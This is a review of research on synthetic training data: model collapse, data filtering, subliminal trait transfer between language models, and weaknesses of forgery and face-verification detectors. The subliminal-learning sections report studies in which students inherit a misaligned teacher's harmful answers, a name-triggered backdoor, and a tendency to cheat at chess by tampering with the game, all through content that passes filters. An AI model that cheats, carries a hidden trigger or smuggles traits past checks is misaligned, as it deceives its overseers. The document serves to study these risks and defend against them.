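Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, assume that developers discard the old data, so each model trains only on fresh natural samples and its predecessor's output. Every round of training introduces a new error, because the denoising network never learns its data perfectly. The next round's natural samples dilute this error by a factor of 1 − r. The measure of error that Khelifa and colleagues use is roughly quadratic, so an error from m rounds ago contributes in proportion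 to

(1 − r)^(2m)

At r = 0.5, an error from ten rounds ago contributes about a millionth of what it did originally. At r = 0.1, it still contributes 12%. If every round introduces an error of the same size, the total levels off at about 1.3 times that size for r = 0.5, 5 times for r = 0.1 and 50 times for r = 0.01. These figures leave out constant factors that the theory doesn't determine.

The theory requires each round's error to be small. In the worst case, the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In an experiment with a ten-dimensional mixture of bell curves, the samples stayed close to the original distribution for 20 generations at r = 0.9 but scattered widely at r = 0.1. Errors can therefore spread a distribution out as well as narrow it.

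Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, assume instead that all the data accumulate. They study a bell curve in any number of dimensions. In each round, developers add a batch to the pool and fit a new curve to everything in it. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when the sum

Σ r_t · b_t / N_(t+1), over all rounds t,

is infinite. Here r_t is the natural share of the batch in round t, b_t is the size of that batch, and N_(t+1) is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the share of the updated pool that consists of new natural data.

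With batches of equal size, b_t / N_(t+1) is roughly 1/t. Any constant natural share r, however small, then guarantees convergence, because the sum of r/t is infinite. Convergence holds even if the share falls to zero slowly enough, for example as 1/log t, but fails if it falls as 1/√t. With no new natural data at all, the expected squared error of the mean ends up between one and two times its initial value, which agrees with the bound of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

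Convergence can be extremely slow, though. The synthetic part of a new batch is centred on the current estimate, so it doesn't correct it. Only the natural part reduces the existing error, by a fraction of about r/t. Over many rounds, these reductions multiply to about t^(−r), or t^(−2r) for the squared error. If r is above one half, the squared error from earlier rounds shrinks faster than the usual 1/N rate at which sampling noise averages out, and the synthetic data don't change the overall rate. If r is below one half, the old errors shrink more slowly than the noise and determine the overall rate.

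| Natural share of new data | Squared error falls as | Increase in total data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 25% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 1% | 1/N^0.02 | About 10¹⁵ times |

In simulations with a natural share of 10%, which started with 20 natural samples and added ten samples per round, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall. By the end, the pool held a million samples, about 100,000 of them natural, but the estimate was only about as accurate as one from a hundred natural samples. A perfect detector of synthetic data would therefore help a lot at this share, but when the natural share is above 50%, its benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

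Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, and the results mostly followed the theory. With some natural pictures in every batch, the generator stayed better than its first version, and it improved faster when the natural share was higher. But when the natural share was small, improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might fix this. The difference may also arise because the theory's bell curve can represent its data exactly, while a neural network adds systematic errors that a small inflow of natural pictures might not correct fast enough.

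Zhang and colleagues, who found that typical bags were lost from generated pictures of clothing, raise two further objections to theories of this kind. First, convergence criteria describe what happens after infinitely many rounds, whereas developers train a limited number of models with a fixed amount of natural data. Second, approximations based on bell curves miss how rare categories disappear, one example at a time.

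### Training on a sample of a growing pool

A developer with a fixed computing budget can't train on all of a growing pool of data and has to draw a sample from it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the disputes over model collapse, describes this as a middle case between replacing old data and accumulating it. In the experiments it cites, the test loss seemed to level off, but nobody had proved that it must.

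In the middle case, unlike under replacement, a later model can relearn a rare word that an earlier model lost. Suppose a word occurs ten times in the original natural text, each generation adds a synthetic batch as large as the original text, and developers always train on a random sample the size of one batch. When the pool contains ten batches, the sample includes only one of the ten original occurrences on average, and it may include none. A model trained on that sample may never use the word. But the original text is still in the pool, so a later sample can include the word again.

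### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Papers often don't state which definition they use, and some switch between several. The table compares the definitions with the results so far.

| What counts as collapse | Replacement | Accumulation without new natural data |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error | Depends on the threshold, which papers often leave undefined | Not found in the language-model experiments |
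| Any rise in average error compared with training on natural data alone | Yes | Yes, in regression |
| Average error that grows without limit | Yes, for the bell curve and in regression | No, in either case |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | Yes, for the bell curve | No, for a bell curve with a large first dataset and unbiased sampling |
| A change in how fast more data reduce the error | Yes | Yes, in regression |
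| Loss or merging of whole groups | Yes, generated faces became nearly identical | Not for major groups of faces |
| Loss of rare cases | Yes, rare words disappear | Partly, glasses became rare in generated faces |
| Invented data unlike anything in the original | Yes, in the OPT-125m experiment | No direct measurement |

Researchers have disagreed about a single graph because they used different criteria for collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a fixed set of real faces plus a growing set of synthetic ones. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise in error, so they concluded that the fixed set of real faces only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

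*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* distinguishes the average over many chains of models from the outcome of a single chain. Under replacement, the two differ for the variance of the bell curve. The paper argues that collapse should refer to single chains, since nobody trains a large language model thousands of times and averages the results. It therefore defines collapse as occurring when the final model is almost certain to stay at least a fixed distance from the truth, however many samples each generation has.

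The choice of definition matters because different failures harm different users. A search company may care most about invented facts, while the loss of rare cases may harm minority groups whose language or appearance is uncommon in the data. Average error can hide the loss of rare cases. If a group makes up 1% of the data and the model's error on it triples, the average rises by only about 2%.

### Checking synthetic data before training

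Developers can also prevent collapse by discarding bad samples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed how good the checker has to be. In their theory, a generator assigns one of two labels to each example and is wrong with probability p. The checker keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the remaining data if

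(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is the *breakdown point*. With unlimited data, the theory predicts that a new model trained on the remaining examples will be perfect if p is below this point and always wrong if p is above it. Suppose a generator is wrong 60% of the time, and the checker keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the remaining examples are then correct. The breakdown point is 0.75, which is above the generator's error rate of 0.6, so the new model can learn the right rule even though the generator is usually wrong.

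The sharp change from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and a simple kind of classifier, so Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task. They trained a generator on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its answer was within 1% of the right one in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases. The candidate it gave the highest probability was that close in only 19.2%, so the generator's own probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were good.

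New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from only a fiftieth as many examples. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. With an imperfect checker, the new models beat the generator when the breakdown point was above about 0.65. This checker kept all the correct answers, so it could let through slightly more than half of the wrong ones and still be useful.

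The checker works because it adds information that the generator doesn't have. For the matrices, that information was the right answer, which software can calculate. For code, it can be a set of tests that the program must pass. A poor checker adds less information, which may explain why filtering didn't save the code models in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

A model that writes better summaries isn't always better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues also had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then trained a new model on a selection of the summaries. Selecting the summaries closest to human ones worked best, but this requires human summaries of the same articles. Selecting the summaries most predictable to Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as selecting at random. When the summaries most predictable to Llama 2 itself were selected, the new model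 did better than the Llama 2 model that wrote them.

Feng and colleagues think new information from human text made the last improvement possible. The generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles, but it then summarised all of them. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the matrix experiment, where the generator couldn't choose its best answers.

### Selection can narrow the data

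A checker can raise the share of correct examples and still reduce variety. Suppose half of a set of programming tasks are easy and half are hard, and a generator solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps only working programs, hard tasks fall from 50% of the data to 10%. A developer who notices this change can correct it by generating more attempts for the hard tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's selection of its own summaries may have favoured examples that are easy to learn, which could cause a similar shift.

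Selection by taste narrows the data more directly, because it removes acceptable items as well as bad ones. For example, a generator might produce two styles of portrait equally often, and people might publish 60% of the portraits in the first style and 40% of those in the second. If the next generator trains only on the published portraits, the odds of the first style rise from even to 1.5 to 1. After five rounds, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so 88% of the portraits are in the first style. This happens even if no one makes a mistake, and each published portrait may look better than the average portrait of the first round. Adding old portraits and new photographs to the training data would slow the change, as in the other loops.

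### Today's web and laboratory practice

The web is much closer to accumulation with an inflow of natural data than to replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading developers have already collected large amounts of text from before chatbots spread, and that training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They also expect better filters and generators to improve data quality.

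On this basis, they predict that the average error of future models will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare cases and think synthetic data may change how much larger datasets help. Schaeffer and two co-authors also worked on other studies of accumulation, including that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their assessment is not independent. But the theory and experiments support the paper's main point, that the most severe results depend on throwing away the old data.

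The natural share of new text may be close to the threshold at which Turgeman and Tirer found that convergence slows. The estimate by Dolezal and colleagues implies that about 65% of new English pages are natural, and Graphite's implies that about half of new articles are, which is almost exactly at the threshold. The comparison is rough, since a language model trained on the web is far more complicated than a bell curve. Still, it suggests that going from a third to two-thirds synthetic text could matter more than going from none to a third.

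Later stages of training can be closer to replacement. The Olmo 3 reasoning model, for example, lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on two other models' solutions. If developers generate a new set of solutions with each new model and discard the old set, rare methods could disappear from the solutions even though they remain in the web text. Checking the final answers would remove wrong solutions but wouldn't bring back the rare methods.

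None of the studies above reports a collapse in a deployed commercial model, but they tested only models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically while synthetic data have spread on the web. This is good evidence that average error hasn't risen catastrophically so far, but weak evidence about rare cases, because better methods and more computing power can raise a model's average performance even as it loses some rare cases. A narrow range of answers from a current chatbot wouldn't prove collapse, since chatbot training narrows a model's output even if the model has never seen synthetic text.

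## Traits that pass through generated data unseen

Model collapse spreads a generator's errors, which can often be detected by comparing the generated data with natural data. Generated data can also transmit traits that appear nowhere in their content. In *subliminal learning*, a model trained on another model's output acquires one of that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

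### The experiment

The *teacher* model writes the data, and the *student* model trains on them. Both start as copies of the same base model. In the best-known version, researchers give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining lists and never receives the system prompt. The researchers then ask it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal.

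Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the student named owls in over 60% of its answers, compared with 12% without this training. Harmful behaviour passed through numbers too. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the Nature paper describes a *misaligned* teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers, one of which Hughes used as a title. Traits also pass through computer code and step-by-step reasoning.

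One control shows that the effect depends on training. The Turkish news site DonanımHaber reports in *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* that the trait did not transfer when researchers showed a model the teacher's output without training the model on it. So the student doesn't seem to be reading a hint about owls in the numbers.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. A version for squared error shows the idea. Let the student have the base model's weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change a, which gave it the trait. For an input x, the matrix J_x describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by approximately J_x · a. If the student takes one small step to reduce this difference over its training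 inputs, its weights change by

Δ = η · Σ J_xᵀ · J_x · a, summed over the training inputs,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

a · Δ = η · Σ |J_x · a|²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change, a, was a small step that reduced some measure of error, such as one that penalizes failing to name owls, the student's step also reduces that error or leaves it unchanged.

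Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is 2w₁ + w₂, and its answer to a number question is w₁ − w₂. Owl training changes the teacher's weights to (0.2, 0.1), which raises its preference for owls to 0.5 and its answer to the number question to 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, a student that starts at (0, 0) and imitates this answer moves to (0.05, −0.05). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but its preference for owls still rises to 0.05. In a different model, where the preference for owls is w₁ + 2w₂, the same step would lower it by 0.05.

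The theorem guarantees only the direction of the change, and the change can be zero. It also assumes a single small step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training by repeating one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

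Their small network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher is trained on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. The student is trained without any digits or labels, yet it recognised 55% of the test digits on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. This works because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers, which the training on noise changes.

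At each of the roughly 300 training steps, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed this overlap from the updates, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment, repeated over many steps, therefore accounts for almost all of the transfer in this network.

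### What the student learns in a language model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and that training a student on numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

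The account also suggests why the teacher and student need the same base model. A vector that makes a model favour owls also affects its other output, including the digits it picks, and these side effects differ between models. A student with another base model would need a different change to reproduce the same digits.

The account has had mixed success at predicting which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the model Qwen2.5-7B did not change its stated favourite animal, and neither did training on the numbers. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transferred preferences for two of the four, rabbits and frogs, to the same model by changing the training settings.

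### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Researchers usually fine-tune open models by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

W′ = W + B · A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

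Feng and colleagues traced the first pattern to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also developed a strong preference for cats, so the effect does not require LoRA.

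How much a trait transfers still depends on settings that a developer would choose for other reasons. Feng and colleagues used the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rates at which the model best predicted new number lists, as an ordinary developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

Nief and colleagues' other objection, about the system prompt, still seems valid. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the default system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so they did not test this.

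### Skills, triggers and cheating

Animal preferences are simple traits that a one-line prompt can also produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three behaviours closer to what a safety researcher would worry about.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Untrained model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
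| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

In the chess test, the model plays an engine so strong that the model can win only by tampering with the game. Students of teachers without the cheating trait cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't in itself cause cheating. The French rule is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The students gave no French answers to prompts with male names or no names.

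For the French rule and the chess test, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which reveal much more about the teacher than the one token it wrote. The French rule also passed to a student trained on the written numbers alone, but that student needed about 3.4 million examples before it gave its first French answers. The dataset with probabilities had 90,000 examples.

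A fourth task was entirely new to the models. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38%. A student trained on the words alone learned to answer in the right format but explained none of the variation.

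This task also shows a limit of the steering-vector account, because the student learned something that one vector at one layer could not reproduce. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues could fit did as well as the student on inputs like those in the teacher's training. On inputs that fell between the training values, the vector explained 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

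### Teachers and students with different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists largely fail to transmit a trait between different base models, and later studies have mostly found the same. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on text generated by a Qwen model that could count letters. Nemotron's accuracy at counting letters was then 9.5%, no better than before, although it reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on the task.

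Traits can sometimes pass between different model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number lists generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen models trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of theirs.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. In *phantom transfer*, a method by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher with a preference, such as for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to show the preference. Students from other model families trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, probably because the filter misses faint clues in the wording. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words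 such as "grace" or "reverence". When they had the answers written again and used a different AI judge as the filter, a student named Catholicism about half as often. So part of the effect is ordinary learning from content, which a better filter can reduce.

### Why filters and penalties don't remove it

The number lists contain no such clues. They would get past a content filter, a fact-checker or a careful reader, because each list is a good answer to its prompt. Testing whether answers are correct can prevent collapse, but it would not help here, because many different answers are acceptable and the signal lies in which of them the teacher tends to choose. The signal's effect depends on the student model's weights, so the same list can be harmless for one student and harmful for another.

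For data like these, the generator's identity matters more than the content. But a model can also pass on a trait by selecting data that others wrote. In *logit-linear selection*, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model prompted to prefer owls scores existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training a student on the pairs that the prompt best explains gives it a preference for owls.

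In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without using a teacher model. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers and left certain numbers out of the training. The most effective numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, no list of suspicious numbers could protect every model.

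Feng and colleagues found that keeping the student close to its original weights, a possible defence, can strengthen the effect. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats, but with a penalty on large weight changes it named them 78% of the time. They suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that the penalty favours simple changes over memorising individual lists.

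*Liminal training* penalises changes in the model's output early in training and then gradually removes the penalty. Its inventors reported that it reduced transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Their own method removes the part of each update that improves the trait. It worked almost perfectly, but it requires a way to measure the trait, so it can't stop a trait that nobody has thought of.

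### Web crawls and deliberate training on a model's output

A web crawl lacks most of the conditions that make transfer strong. A new model trained from scratch starts from random weights that no generator on the web shares, so the theorem doesn't apply. The crawl also contains no token probabilities, and it mixes text from many generators with natural text. Feng and colleagues weakened phantom transfer in an experiment by replacing some of the teacher's answers with clean ones. None of these studies trained a model from scratch on a mixed crawl, but their results suggest that subliminal learning is a minor risk there compared with what generated pages openly contain.

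The risk is higher when someone fine-tunes an existing open model on web text, because chatbots with the same base model may have written some of it. It is highest when a developer deliberately trains one model on another's output. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher's to improve the results, which also creates the shared start that the theorem requires. Some developers also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial datasets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could strengthen the transfer, but they did not test this.

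A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher with a different base model and by testing the teacher for unwanted traits before it writes any data. Both precautions require knowing which model wrote the data. The finished student also needs testing, because the same data can have little effect under one training setup and a strong effect under another. But these tests can miss a trait that depends on context. For example, a test of the French-speaking students would have found nothing wrong if it had included no female names.

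## Why detecting fakes for people does not protect models

A developer who collects data from the web often can't tell whether a model generated it, or which model did. The developer could try to separate generated items from natural ones with a forgery detector. But researchers built most of these detectors to help people, such as an editor deciding whether to print a photograph, and protecting a model is a different task.

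| | Protecting a person | Protecting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | A viewer, listener or reader | A model, often with no person involved |
| What counts as harm | Someone believes something false | The model gives worse outputs or learns the wrong thing |
| What needs judging | Usually one item | One input, or a whole training set |
| Costly errors | Believing a fake, or calling a real photograph fake | Accepting items that make the model worse, or discarding useful rare ones |
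| What has to match the real thing | Whatever a person can see, hear or understand | The statistical features that the model uses |

A training set can harm a model even if every item in it is fine, for example when rare cases are missing. A detector that scores items one by one can't detect this. One bad picture among a million training examples has almost no effect on the model, whereas one fake face can be enough to get into someone else's bank account.

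People and models can also respond differently to the same picture. *DiffAttack* (2026) compares several ways of altering portraits to deceive face-recognition software. Some methods left ghosting and unnatural skin that would be obvious to a person, but still deceived the software. The study's own method also deceived it, using natural-looking faces that a person checking the pictures would have had no reason to object to.

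Such differences also occur without deliberate attacks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* that image classifiers make consistently different mistakes from people, even when the classifiers are more accurate overall. A person's judgment of a picture therefore does not reliably predict how a model will respond to it.

### How well people recognise fakes

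In *Seeing is not always believing*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people 100 pictures each and asked which were generated. The generated pictures came from Midjourney v5, and annotators had removed the obvious fakes. Participants were wrong 38.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 66.9% of the photographs and 55.8% of the generated pictures. The best participant got 73% right and the worst 40%. Experience with image generators improved accuracy by less than three percentage points. A detector trained only on pictures from other generators was wrong about 13% of the time on the same test.

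Later research also finds that people are poor at spotting fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of generated faces and concludes that untrained people are often close to chance on high-quality ones. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies of text, images and audio in which people did only slightly better than guessing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that teaching people strategies for spotting fake videos helps only slightly, if at all. People and detectors tend to make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can help. However, a wrong answer from the detector can also mislead the person.

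### New generators, compression and resizing

Detectors work very well on pictures from the generators they were trained on, according to Tariang and colleagues. They cite evidence that detectors also work on pictures from a new generator if its architecture resembles that of an older one. Detectors work less well on pictures from generators with unfamiliar designs and on compressed or resized pictures.

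Recent tests usually report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracies on real and generated pictures. Guessing gives 50%. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on 20 sets of pictures, without retraining them for compression or resizing. A lower JPEG quality setting means stronger compression.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 30 | Half size |
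|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

CuRe is the study's own method, so its results need an independent check. If they are confirmed, better design can largely solve the problem of compression. Robustness to one kind of processing doesn't guarantee robustness to another, since GAPL lost about 17 points under strong compression but none under shrinking.

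The choice of test pictures matters at least as much. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested UnivFD on Chameleon, the collection that people find very hard, and the detector scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. Two other published detectors scored 51% and 52%, and DRCT scored 69%. One of these detectors, NPR, scored 75% on pictures from Reddit but only 50% on pictures from Facebook. The two sites may process uploads differently or attract pictures from different generators.

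*AIGI-26* (2026) tested detectors on newer generators, and the detectors' accuracy on many of them was between 41% and 74%. Detectors give each picture a score, and part of the problem is the cut-off above which a picture counts as generated. On one generator, three detectors had accuracies of only 57% to 59%, but their *average precision*, which measures how well the scores rank generated pictures above real ones regardless of the cut-off, was above 90%. The scores therefore separated the two kinds of picture fairly well, but applying the fixed cut-off discarded most of that information.

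Tariang and colleagues describe the same problem with an older detector. A cut-off of zero separated real pictures very well from those made by the generator it was trained on, but recognising pictures from Adobe Firefly required a lower cut-off. An operator can't choose the right cut-off for a new generator without labelled examples of its output.

Some detectors need no training. One method passes a picture through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder and measures how much it changes, because generated pictures tend to change less than photographs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) scored this method by the probability that a random generated picture gets a higher score than a random real one. Small technical choices, such as which network compares the pictures before and after, can determine whether compression hurts or helps. Compression lowered the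 probability from 0.825 to 0.776 with one network and raised it from 0.740 to 0.762 with another.

High scores can also come from faults in the test. In the widely used GenImage collection, real and generated pictures are compressed differently, so a detector can do well by recognising JPEG compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compressed the generated pictures too, to reduce this bias. Sharma and colleagues left the well-known detector DIRE out of their comparison because its training data had a similar fault.

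Competition organisers have responded with harder tests. Boulila, Qu and Li (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a competition that used pictures from 42 generators and applied 36 kinds of processing. According to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a fixed list of processing steps still covers only part of what happens to pictures in real use, such as being captured in a screenshot or photographed on a screen.

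Detectors can even miss fakes that a person would spot. Sharma and colleagues tested six specialised detectors on 5,000 generated pictures with visible faults. CNNSpot recognised only three of them as fake (0.06%). Three other detectors recognised between 12% and 22%, and the best two recognised 76% and 81%. CNNSpot was trained on pictures from a single GAN, so a six-fingered hand in a picture from a newer generator probably has no effect on its output.

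How much a detector's failure matters depends on what causes the model's errors. If low-level traces make a captioning model miss objects, compression that hides those traces from the detector may also make the picture less harmful. But if the harm comes from the content, as with a swapped face, compression can hide the picture's origin without reducing the harm.

### Swapped faces

Face-verification software compares a new picture of a face with pictures that the real person supplied earlier. A network turns the new face into a vector v and the earlier ones into vectors whose average is m. The software accepts the person if

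cos(v, m) ≥ θ,

where the cosine measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are, and θ is a threshold. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly rejects the right person as often as it wrongly accepts someone else. A forgery detector also has an equal error rate, where it misses fakes as often as it rejects real items.

In *DeepFakes*, an early study, Korshunov and Marcel (2018) tested two face verification systems on videos of 32 people in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. They made 320 low-quality videos, with faces of 64 by 64 pixels, and 320 high-quality ones, with faces of 128 by 128. They set the systems' threshold using real videos, on which both systems made almost no errors.

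| | Real videos | Low-quality swaps | High-quality swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.03% equal error rate | 88.75% accepted | 85.62% accepted |
| Facenet | 0.00% equal error rate | 94.38% accepted | 95.00% accepted |
| Best forgery detector tested | | 3.33% equal error rate | 8.97% equal error rate |

Better video quality nearly tripled the detector's error rate on face swaps but made almost no difference to how often the verification systems accepted them, because a face swap copies the identifying features that those systems compare. VGG accepted a slightly larger share of the low-quality swaps than of the high-quality ones. Facenet was more accurate than VGG on ordinary photographs but more vulnerable to the swaps, so better recognition of real faces gave no protection.

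These systems are old, but commercial products have shown the same weakness. *Security Implications of Deepfakes in Face Authentication* (Šalko, Firc and Malinka, 2024) deceived two commercial face-recognition systems with generated faces. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) made 1,000 swapped pictures with two face-swapping programs, and every commercial service it tested matched more than 90% of them to the person whose face had been copied. Both results are for particular products and fakes, and don't show how often such attacks succeed against a bank that also checks the customer's phone or location.

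The 2025 review *Face Deepfakes* considers online checks more vulnerable to fakes than in-person checks. Many online services ask users to blink or move to prove that a live person is present, and current fakes can imitate these movements.

A forgery detector can help. Suppose a bank uses Facenet followed by the best detector from the 2018 study, and the two make mistakes independently. Facenet accepts 95% of the high-quality swaps and the detector misses 8.97% of those, so about 8.5% of the swaps get past both. But the detector also rejects about 9% of genuine customers, almost all of whom Facenet alone would have accepted. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and what the bank can offer a rejected customer, such as a video call with an employee.

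### Synthetic records for automated checks

Some synthetic data are meant only for machines. In *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, Arthur and Schwartz (2026) distinguish *perceptual realism*, which convinces a person who looks or listens, from *statistical realism*, which passes a machine's checks of distributions and correlations. They use the term *synthetic evidence* for generated material intended for a machine in a closed process, such as a scientific dataset or a fraud-detection system.

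In one case study, researchers trained the network of an image generator on about 48,000 records from the 1994 US census and produced three sets of 5,000 synthetic records. A standard software audit, which compares the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns, gave the sets overall scores of 82% to 87%. But between 12% and 70% of the records in each set were logically wrong. Some had negative capital gains, and others listed a woman as a husband. A person reading such a record would question it immediately, but the audit doesn't check whether the values in a row make sense together.

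A higher audit score didn't reliably mean better records. The set that scored 87% had errors in 14% of its rows, while a set that scored 84% had errors in 12%. The synthetic sets also had a smaller share of unusual people than the census data. Foreign-born people made up 10.8% of the real records but only 4.6% to 7.8% of the synthetic ones. Income classifiers trained on the synthetic records did badly on real high earners, with F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.25, compared with about 0.87 for everyone else. A developer who relied on the audit would have had no warning that the resulting model was poor.

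The study is weaker evidence that such records would deceive a working system. Arthur and Schwartz used one public dataset and tested the records with an audit, not with a bank's or a statistics office's own checks. Their software found the contradictions with simple rules, so an operator could find them too. The study does show that an audit of columns can miss errors in rows.

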